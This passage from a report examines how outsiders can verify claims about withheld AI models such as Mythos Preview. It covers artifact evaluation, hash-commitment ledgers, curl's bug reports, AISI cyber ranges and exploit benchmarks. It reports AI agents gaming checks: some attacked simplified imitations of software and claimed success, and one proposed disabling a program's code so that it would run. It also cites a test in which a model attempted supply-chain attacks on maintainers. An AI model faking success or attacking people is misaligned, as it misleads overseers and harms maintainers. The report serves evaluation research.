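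Finding such errors requires a new experiment. Schloegel and colleagues ran one on DARWIN, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide how to vary its inputs. They replaced the algorithm with random choices and found no significant difference in performance. DARWIN still worked, but they could not show that the evolutionary algorithm was the reason. Zilberman and Moore, in *Thoughts about Artifact Badging*, similarly warn that badges focused on reusability may miss limitations in how researchers built or evaluated a system.

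Working code also does not prove that it produced the published numbers. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) point out that authors could submit code that gives plausible results but report figures from a more favourable run. They propose signed records of each experiment to address this problem.

Counts of discovered flaws need separate checking, because a tool can run perfectly and still report flaws that are trivial or imaginary. Researchers often cite how many CVEs (public identifiers for reported vulnerabilities) they received. Schloegel and colleagues examined 339 CVEs claimed in 35 fuzzing papers. Software maintainers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%, while 11% were invalid. The remaining 26% were marked as reserved, so their details were not public. In one case, six CVEs referred to a single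 bug.

The SoFi paper, which presents a tool for testing browsers, claimed seven vulnerabilities in major browser engines. The engines' developers had rejected all seven as invalid, six of them before the submission deadline. Schloegel and colleagues assume that the report numbers were hidden to keep the submission anonymous, which would have stopped reviewers from looking up the outcome. An AI developer that withholds the details of its model's discoveries likewise stops outsiders from checking whether they were rejected.

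### Whether committees help

The evidence is mixed, partly because making artifacts available is a different goal from making them work.

Olszewski and colleagues (2023) compared the share of papers with public code before and after 2020, when USENIX Security introduced its artifact evaluation committee. They shuffled the yearly figures between the two periods 10,000 times, and 6.8% of the shuffles produced a larger difference than the observed one (*p* = 0.068). They concluded that the difference was not significant, since the result missed the usual 5% threshold and they preferred an even stricter one.

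The test could easily have missed a real effect. It covered only three years after the change and pooled all four conferences, although only USENIX Security had a committee during those years. It also could not separate the effect of a committee from that of anything else that changed around 2020.

The same study had more encouraging results on whether the code works. At USENIX Security from 2020 to 2022, artifacts that had gone through the committee ran more often than those that had not, though there were too few to test the difference statistically. Keita and Homan misreport this, writing that committees brought no significant improvement in "artifact availability or functionality". The original study tested only availability for statistical significance.

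The 2025 study had enough artifacts to test whether evaluated ones were more likely to run. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts were 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval ran from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely, so evaluation there may have helped, made no difference or been associated with slightly worse artifacts. Across the two conferences, about half of the artifacts with the Functional badge ran, as did two-thirds of those with the Reproduced badge (only 22 artifacts), compared with 15% of those never submitted for evaluation.

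Olszewski and colleagues think the procedure explains the difference between the conferences. ACSAC's reviewers and authors exchange messages for about a month, and the authors can correct the artifact during that time. WiSec's committee tried each artifact as submitted and reported the result. The explanation is plausible, but the conferences also differ in size, funding and how prominently they advertise the process.

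Neither study can rule out that careful authors are more likely to volunteer. A conference could test this by randomly choosing which artifacts to evaluate, but none of these studies used random selection. USENIX Security '26 makes only the availability check compulsory, so other evaluation is still voluntary.

Badges seem fairly reliable when researchers check them soon after they are awarded. In the 2023 study, the team followed the published instructions for 19 artifacts that USENIX Security had evaluated in 2022, and agreed with the committee's badges for 15. Most of the disagreements came from outdated software or from files that only the committee had permission to see. Restricted access would affect every badge awarded in a confidential review, because later readers could not repeat the committee's work.

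Five of the eight fuzzing papers that Schloegel and colleagues examined had passed some form of artifact evaluation. None of the five had the Reproduced badge, so no committee had certified the results that later could not be reproduced. But a reader who saw a badge on MemLock or FishFuzz might have trusted the paper's comparisons more than the badge justified.

In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) accept that evaluation has made artifacts better and more available, but argue that it has not led researchers to build on each other's work. They propose keeping artifacts on shared research computers, where others can update them while the published version is preserved. This would help with ordinary research code, but for a claim about a particular checkpoint of an AI model, the preserved version matters more than the updated ones.

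### AI agents that rebuild exploits and evaluate artifacts

Most of the work in a re-run is installing software and fixing errors, so several teams have tried giving it to AI agents, language models that can run commands and act on the results.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that reproduces published vulnerabilities. Some of its agents rebuild the vulnerable software, some produce an exploit and a program to verify it, and others criticise the work. The team gave it 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025, with limits of 45 minutes and $5 each. It reproduced 428 of them (51%) at an average cost of $2.77.

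That is far cheaper than the human effort in the 2018 study, although the two samples differ and CVE-GENIE could often use published exploits and fixes. In a smaller test, the team withheld the developers' fixes for 15 vulnerabilities that the system had reproduced consistently, and it reproduced only ten of them. Someone checking a secret AI discovery might have no published fix.

The system failed on almost half of these published vulnerabilities, most of which were presumably real. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on a related system, reports 413 failures. Of these, 198 attempts hit the time or cost limit, 110 failed during set-up and 52 had other technical errors, which together make up 87% of the total. A reviewer who treated each failure as evidence against the vulnerability would usually have been wrong.

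Repeating the attempt also helped. On a set of 60 vulnerabilities, the number of successes rose over several runs and levelled off at the seventh. Most of the variation came from setting up the software. In one case, an agent broke its environment by changing a system setting, and starting over fixed the problem.

Agents can also report success when they have failed. When CVE-GENIE's agents could not install the real software, they sometimes built a simplified imitation and attacked that instead. Removing the agents that criticised the work increased false reproductions by 47% in the 15-vulnerability test. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) describes a similar gap between running exploit code and triggering the flaw. It screened 20 agents and tested the best three on 80 web vulnerabilities. The agents handled flaws in simple software libraries well but consistently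 failed on services with several connected parts and a login.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models would probably succeed more often, but the risk of false success may not fall as quickly, so a reviewer would still need to confirm that the agent tested the right software and triggered the right flaw.

Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, also used agents to evaluate research artifacts, and compared the results with the human results from the 2023 study. Their full system correctly predicted whether an artifact would run in 72% of 126 cases. A program that always answered "does not run" would have scored 74%, because that share of the artifacts did not run. The agent that installs the code was more useful. It set up 28% of the artifacts that people had been able to run by following the instructions, and recorded the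 errors for the others. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

During development, Heye and colleagues' agent once proposed disabling all of a program's code so that it would run without errors, and the team changed the prompts to prevent this. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) takes a firmer approach in its study of 117 papers produced by AI agents. The AI reviewers had read-only access to the files behind each paper, so they could compare its numbers with the recorded results but could not alter the evidence. Two of the study's authors then checked every paper themselves.

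Clearer rules may also help. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, argue that badge policies define each badge but don't specify the checks a reviewer should perform. They wrote explicit criteria and tried them on 60 software engineering artifacts. Agents given the criteria exactly matched the human-approved badges 11 to 28 percentage points more often than agents given only ACM's policy. The artifacts were ordinary research software, so the experiment did not test how agents would judge an exploit or a claim about an AI model.

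Confidentiality limits which agents a committee could use. Heye and colleagues recommend developing models that reviewers can run on their own computers. They tried one with three billion parameters, but many of its commands were invalid and it soon stopped producing new fixes for errors. They used a model hosted by OpenAI instead, but a committee could not send an exploit under embargo to a hosted model.

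## Checking what the model produced

A developer can keep a model closed and still let outsiders examine its outputs, such as exploits, mathematical proofs and reports of software flaws. Much of the public evidence about Mythos Preview consists of such outputs.

### What Anthropic claimed and showed in April 2026

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They said it had already found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

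Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, by asking both to write exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, but the post does not give its number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate its success rate. The target was also a stand-in for the browser that lacked some of Firefox's defences.

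Outsiders could check only a small part of this. The post described in detail one flaw each in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD, and two exploits for Linux flaws that developers had fixed more than a year earlier. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw with no human help after the first request. It adds that another company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with a person guiding it. Someone with both exploits could run them to confirm that they work, but probably could not tell which one had needed guidance.

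To support the claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, Anthropic had security contractors review 198 of its reports by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this agreement held for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

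Schneier and Lie object in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that agreement about severity does not measure the false-alarm rate. They add that, in tests, similar models that caught nearly every real flaw also reported plausible flaws in correct code. The 198 reports had also been filtered. A second run of Mythos Preview had screened out reports it judged false or trivial, and Anthropic sends contractors only the most severe of the rest. The April post did not give the false-alarm rate before this filtering.

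The omission matters less for memory errors, because a standard testing tool can detect them as they happen, which makes the model's report easy to confirm. All 112 Firefox reports that Anthropic had earlier produced with Opus 4.6 and sent to Mozilla were real. No comparable tool exists for logic flaws, such as a way around a login page, and Carlini and colleagues concede that they cannot validate those as reliably.

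In May Anthropic published results from a review of part of the output, 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Nearly all the reviewers came from six outside security firms. They judged 90.6% of the findings to be real, but only 62.4% to be of high or critical severity. April's 89% would have led readers to expect much more accurate severity ratings.

Schneier was still dissatisfied in June, when he complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also wrote that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws, but he lacked the data to either confirm or refute Anthropic's claim.

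### How a hash commitment works

Since Anthropic could not describe unfixed flaws, the April post included hash commitments to 15 documents about them. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. Anyone can compute a file's hash almost instantly, and the same file always gives the same hash. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make two files with the same hash.

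Suppose a model finds a flaw in the login module of a mail server, and the maintainers need three months to fix it.

1. On 1 March the developer writes a file that contains the words "mail server, login module, missing length check" and a long random number.
2. It computes the file's hash and publishes only the hash.
3. Somebody unconnected with the developer saves a dated copy of the hash.
4. On 1 June, after the fix, the developer publishes the file, including the random number.
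5. Anyone can now hash the file and compare the result with the copy from March.

If the two hashes match, the developer had exactly this file by the date of the copy. The hashes would differ if the developer had changed "login" to "search" after reading about somebody else's discovery.

The random number prevents guessing. If the mail server has 200 modules and there are 50 common kinds of flaw, only 10,000 descriptions of this form are possible. Without the random number, an attacker could hash all of them in under a second, see which one matches, and learn about the flaw three months before the fix. With a 256-bit random number, the attacker would have to try about 10^77 numbers for each description.

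### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

In May Anthropic began publishing a ledger of hash commitments for flaws that it has reported to maintainers or plans to report. The ledger held 7,349 hashes on 2 November, according to Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). All use SHA-3-512, a standard hash function.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of each hashed document: the project, the location and type of the flaw, severity ratings, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw and a hash of the program that demonstrates it. The list does not include a random value. This is unlikely to matter for a full report, because an attacker would have to guess the exact wording of several paragraphs. But Anthropic leaves some fields empty when it lacks the information, and a very short entry would be easier to guess. Adding a random value would remove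 this risk and take almost no effort.

When Anthropic reveals a document, a matching hash proves that nobody has altered it since the hash became public. It does not prove that the flaw it describes is real. Carlini and colleagues point out that, as far as readers can tell, the files behind their April hashes "could be empty". After the reveal, people can read the document, reproduce the flaw and look for the maintainers' fix. They still cannot tell from the hash whether a model or a person wrote the document.

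The "date committed" in the ledger doesn't prove that Anthropic had a report by that date. Anthropic takes the date from its own records, and says that it can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first listed. Suppose an entry is dated 1 June, and a rival publishes the same flaw on 10 June. If the hash is in a copy of the ledger that somebody archived on 9 June, Anthropic had the report before the rival published. If the hash appears only in copies from September, Anthropic could have written the report after reading the rival's.

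Such gaps did occur. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had added nothing to the ledger in the first three weeks, although ten findings had passed its 90-day disclosure deadline. Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the first update came only in late August. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. The model may well have found these independently, but only a hash that outsiders recorded before the fix could prove it.

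An outside record must contain the hashes to help date particular findings. In an email titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) told a public security mailing list on 23 May that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries. The email is good evidence of the ledger's size that day, but it cannot date any particular finding because it does not include the hashes. Anthropic now also publishes a single hash of all the data behind each version of the dashboard. Anyone who saves that hash can later detect changes to that version.

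A developer could also mislead readers by publishing hashes for a thousand suspected flaws and revealing only the fifty that turned out to be real. Anthropic makes this harder by promising never to remove a hash and to mark the entries it withdraws. Readers can therefore count the withdrawn entries and use an archived copy of the list to check that no entries have disappeared.

The public cannot yet interpret the number of withdrawn entries. Garrity found 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones, and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known, or when it edits the report, because the edited version needs a new hash. If it withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and the date, so a corrected typo looks the same as a false alarm. Anthropic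 could fix this by publishing a short reason for each withdrawal, which would not expose any flaw.

The rules also apply only to findings that Anthropic chose to enter in the ledger. By November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and at least 80% of them had no hash there.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The dashboard of 2 November gives these totals for open-source software:

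| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Models proposed a candidate flaw | 37,966 | |
| Outside firms reviewed it | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Outside firms confirmed it | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

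Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request, without a review by an outside firm. It warns that these 3,225 reports may include false alarms.

The 94.2% applies only to the findings that the firms reviewed and may not hold for the other 83%. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe, so the 6,376 reviewed are not a random sample. They may be more likely to be real than the rest, which include every crash and hypothesis that the models produced. The published figures are consistent with a share of real flaws among all candidates anywhere from 15.8%, if none of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates are real, to 99%, if all of them are.

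Anthropic could narrow this range cheaply by having the firms review 400 of the unreviewed candidates, chosen at random. The result would normally be within five percentage points of the true share.

Selection can also explain why agreement on severity ratings rose. In May, reviewers agreed with a rating of high or critical for 69% of the flaws they judged real. In the November figures, the firms agreed with 96% of such ratings. The models may have improved, but the November comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic has less reason to include a finding that a firm has downgraded to low severity. Even among the findings in the ledger, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

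Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. Anthropic says this is because many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude's ratings don't take into account. That is plausible, but the maintainers' rating is still the better guide to how much danger a flaw poses to a project's users.

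A released fix is better evidence than a firm's confirmation, because Anthropic pays the firms and does not usually pay the maintainers. Anthropic calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure, though a slow one. The low number so far is weak evidence of how many reports are false, because many maintainers are overwhelmed. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that security reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day. An organisation with enough staff can fix vulnerabilities quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

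The November totals say even less about Mythos Preview in particular, because they combine its findings with those of other Claude models.

### What curl's maintainers found

Curl is a good test case because Stenberg publishes what happens to the reports he receives. Anthropic offered the project access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but the project never received it. Someone who already had access ran a scan for the project and sent the results.

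The report of 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it found more or better flaws than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

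Stenberg acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to Mythos Preview in one way, because the earlier tools had already found the easy bugs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry likewise attributed the result to curl's security rather than the model's weakness. However, a later curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, which SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* credits to a community effort after the Mythos scan. The scan had evidently missed at least some of these. It is unknown whether a longer or better-directed scan would have caught them, because Stenberg neither chose nor reports the prompts or the budget.

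In late October curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects for security flaws. The first batch arrived on 5 November, with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg gives the team's initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict by curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
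| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified what curl considers a vulnerability. Anthropic could correctly quote the first figure as the "true positive rate" and curl the second, so the term is meaningless until the person using it explains what counts as true. Curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which lowered its figure somewhat. Stenberg does not know which model the service uses, so the batch is evidence about Anthropic's scanning and not specifically about Mythos Preview.

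### Whether smaller models recognise the same flaws

A developer that withholds a model usually claims that the model can do something dangerous and implies that models already available cannot. The security company AISLE tested that implication in April by showing small, cheap models flaws from Anthropic's announcement.

Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it fully, another explained it partly, and the rest failed.

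AISLE made the task much easier than the one Anthropic described. Each model received only the function that contained the flaw, with some background about it, whereas Mythos Preview started from the whole program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester, points out that the OpenBSD prompt even told the models which operations to think about. Fort acknowledges that the models had no tools and could not run code, and that AISLE did not ask them to build a working exploit.

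A model that called every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. After a reader raised this problem, AISLE gave seven of the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one recognised it as safe on every attempt, and four failed every time. Even a much lower rate of false alarms would be a serious burden in a real search. If a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a model catches all five but wrongly flags 5% of the others, its users would have to find the five real flaws among about 500 false ones.

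The code-scanning company Semgrep ran a more realistic test, described in *Needles and haystacks*. It gave several leading public models the complete files containing the two flaws and tested each model eight times. Semgrep reports that none of the models found either flaw, and that most still failed when it pointed them to the right function.

AISLE then built a system that searches whole programs without a person selecting the code. *System Over Model* reports that this system repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using models as small as the one in AISLE's first test. *System Over Model, Tested* describes how clearbluejar ran the system on about 50 files with two models that anyone can download. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but listed it among many false alarms.

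These experiments suggest that small models can help find simple flaws if someone builds a good system around them and filters the results. They do not show that the models could match Mythos Preview on harder flaws or on writing exploits. AISLE also sells a competing product. According to the essay, Schneier, who has cited AISLE's work to support his criticism, apparently advises the company. Neither point makes the results wrong, and AISLE published the full transcripts so that others can check them.

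Anthropic's account of what Mythos Preview did could be true even if AISLE were entirely right, because the dispute is about how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. Outputs from Mythos Preview alone cannot settle that. Someone also has to give other models the same task, with the same information and a similar budget.

### Attacks on HAWK and AES

Software flaws are relatively easy to confirm, because a tester can run the program and see whether the flaw appears. Verification is much harder when there is nothing to run, as with two cryptography results that Anthropic announced in July 2026.

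*Anthropic's Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview roughly halved the effective key length of HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents that had reached the third round of a US government selection process. For the smallest version, the estimated work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions remain impractical to break, and nobody uses HAWK yet.

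The other result concerns AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but this does not affect full AES.

The HAWK attack comes with a program that runs in a few hours against a small version of HAWK, which its designers had published as a challenge. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green calls checking an attack like this "extremely easy", since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. An outsider could also test such an attack without seeing the code, by generating a new key pair, giving the developer only the public key and asking for a signature on a message the outsider chooses. A valid signature would show that the developer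 can break that version. The conclusion about larger keys would still rest on mathematical analysis.

No one can run the AES attack, because it needs about 2^89 operations and the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. A computer that performed a million billion operations a second would need about 20,000 years for the operations alone. The only way to check the claimed speed-up is to follow the argument on paper, and Green thought it unclear how much of it would remain if someone worked out every detail.

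Anthropic had the same difficulty. The model took about a week to develop the attack, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They were not cryptography specialists, so experts might have been quicker. Green writes that models are better at producing results that merely look real than real ones, which makes verification the bottleneck.

Machine-checked proofs can remove part of the review, so that reviewers don't have to look for errors in hundreds of steps. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true as stated, whether a person or a model wrote it.

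Reviewers still have to read the theorem and its definitions, as Green stresses. Suppose a developer claims that an attack is 500 times faster than any other, and supplies a proof that it needs at most a certain number of operations. If the formal definition of an operation leaves out memory look-ups, the proof checker Lean will accept the proof even if those look-ups make the attack slower than the previous best. Only an expert in the field is likely to notice the omission, but reading a page of definitions is far less work than checking the whole argument.

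A full proof may also reveal the attack. The developer could publish the theorem and a hash of the proof, and let a few experts run the checker in private. Everyone else would then have to trust those experts, unless the developer used a zero-knowledge proof.

### Output evidence and the four questions

| Evidence | Does the artifact work? | Did this model produce it? | How much help and money? | How often does the model succeed? |
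|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit or attack that outsiders run | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maintainers' fix | Yes, for the flaw but not for any exploit | No | No | No |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes, if experts have checked the theorem | No | No | No |
| Revealed hash commitment | No | No, but it can rule out copying from later work | No | Only if the developer commits to every attempt |
| Review by outside firms | Yes, for the findings reviewed | No | No | Share of real flaws among those reviewed |
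| Developer's own logs and costs | No | Only on the developer's word | Only on the developer's word | Only on the developer's word |

Outputs are strongest on whether the artifact works. For the other questions they offer at best indirect evidence.

A large volume of results can be evidence that a model produced them. A company would struggle to hire enough experts to write thousands of valid reports on 680 projects in a year, so it is reasonable to believe that AI did most of the work. This does not show which checkpoint was used, and the argument does not apply to a single spectacular result, which a skilled person could have produced. For the AES attack, Anthropic published the model's written reasoning from the session in which the model found the main idea. This makes the company's account more credible, but nobody without the model can check that the text is genuine or complete.

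Anthropic has been fairly open about the human help involved and the cost. It said each of the two cryptographic results cost roughly $100,000. A researcher with a background in theoretical computer science gave the model occasional guidance on HAWK. For AES, another researcher built the scaffold and repeatedly prompted the model to continue after it had responded that the problem was too hard. The finished attacks show none of this, so a less candid developer could have left it out.

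Outputs are weakest as evidence of a model's success rate, because failed attempts usually leave nothing to publish. Anthropic named five other algorithms on which the model made progress, with gains ranging from practical attacks on weakened versions of two ciphers to improvements of less than tenfold on the other three algorithms. It did not say how many algorithms the model had tried without success. To measure a success rate, outsiders would need either a complete record of attempts that they had reason to trust or the chance to set the model their own tasks.

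## Testing an unreleased model from outside

A developer can let outside evaluators set tasks for a model through an API without giving them a copy of the model. To test hacking ability, the evaluators build a practice target, usually a group of virtual machines, and a scaffold that runs the model's commands on the target. They can keep the target, the scaffold and a record of every run.

The developer and the outside evaluators first agree on which checkpoint to test, how long the test will last and which safeguards will be on. Evaluators who want to measure ability ask for a version with its safeguards off, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They run each task several times, count the successes and read the records to see how the model achieved them. Because they also see the failures, they can estimate a success rate.

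### The UK test of Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models before and after release, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April 2026. It reports results from two kinds of test.

In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged the scores over five runs, each using up to 50 million tokens.

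These challenges test skills one at a time. To find out whether a model can combine them, AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview, given up to 100 million tokens per attempt, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so a tester who allowed more tokens would probably have seen a better result.

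The range was easier to attack than many real networks because it had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had gained access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

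Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and never reached the part the range was meant to test.

### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. It excludes lower rates because, even at 6.7%, the model would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time. It excludes higher rates because, at 65.2%, the model would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. An attacker would need about 15 attempts on average to succeed once at the lowest rate in the interval, and fewer than two at the highest.

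Ten failures in a row also don't rule out a substantial success rate. A model with a true success rate of *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For ten attempts, this probability falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26. An evaluator who has seen no success in ten attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 26%.

A model with a much lower success rate can still be dangerous. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, evaluators would need 299 failures in a row. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that would take about 30 billion tokens.

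These calculations account only for chance. They assume that attempts are independent and that the evaluators' scaffold and budget are as good as an attacker's. If a fault in the scaffold makes the model fail, it will probably fail all 299 times, and the result will be falsely reassuring.

AISI published its counts, so readers can calculate the uncertainty. Some evaluators report it directly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for the exploit-writing scores of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested in July.

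### How a later checkpoint changed the result

After its April report, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that estimates of what the best models can do may need to change even when no new model comes out.

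The three completed runs prove that the newer checkpoint could solve Cooling Tower, but they are weaker evidence that it was better than the older one. If two equally good checkpoints had ten attempts each at The Last Ones and nine successes between them, the successes would be split at least as unevenly as three and six by chance about 37% of the time. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, one of two equally good checkpoints would get all three successes by chance about 21% of the time.

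Other tests also favoured the newer version. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compared public results for both checkpoints and found the newer one much stronger. By Epoch AI's account, Anthropic's partners had been using this version since 7 April. If so, AISI's first report described a weaker model than the one in use, even though it came out after the launch.

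The mix-up contributed to a public argument. Some people said Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI found that this was roughly true of the early checkpoint but not of the April one. Both sides could cite real tests of "Mythos Preview" because the name covered two versions.

### Benchmarks for writing exploits

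A benchmark gives many models the same tasks under the same rules, so their results are easier to compare than results from a custom test. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark of exploit writing was hard enough to measure the model's ability. Two such benchmarks appeared within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's results on both.

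ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, tests models on 41 flaws that developers have already fixed in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and has 300 turns to write an exploit. A program then checks which of 16 increasingly serious capabilities the exploit achieves. It repeats the harder checks under varied conditions so that an exploit can't pass by supplying a memorised answer. Across two variants of the test with three trials each, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so for any flaw with the standard scaffold.

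Lee and Brumley did not need access to the model. Anthropic ran the test on its own models and sent them all the results and transcripts, which they verified. This is similar to what an artifact committee does, and it is good evidence that the exploits work. It is weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds, because Lee and Brumley could not easily have detected any runs that Anthropic had left out.

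All 41 flaws were public, so a model might have seen exploits for some of them during training. Expert reading helped with this problem. Lee wrote that one of Mythos Preview's exploits followed a plan that Lee and another specialist had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. The model had no public description of that plan to copy. The updated version of Anthropic's own benchmark, SCONE-bench, deals with the problem by using only attacks on financial software that became public after the models' training data ended, but this left just 12 tasks.

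ExploitGym is larger, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. Models have two hours for each, with some of the usual defences turned off. Mythos Preview captured the flag on 226 tasks, 157 of them by using the intended flaw and the rest by using a different one. The count of 157 is the better measure of whether a model can exploit a flaw it is given, and 226 is the better measure of whether it can break in at all.

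The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that probably only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in the way the task requires. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are therefore 17% of all the tasks but about 27% of the solvable ones.

Good benchmarks quickly become too easy. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by September. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability.

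AISI has the same difficulty with its shorter tasks. It uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. In February it estimated that time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but it understates what they could do with more tokens.

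### Epoch AI's review

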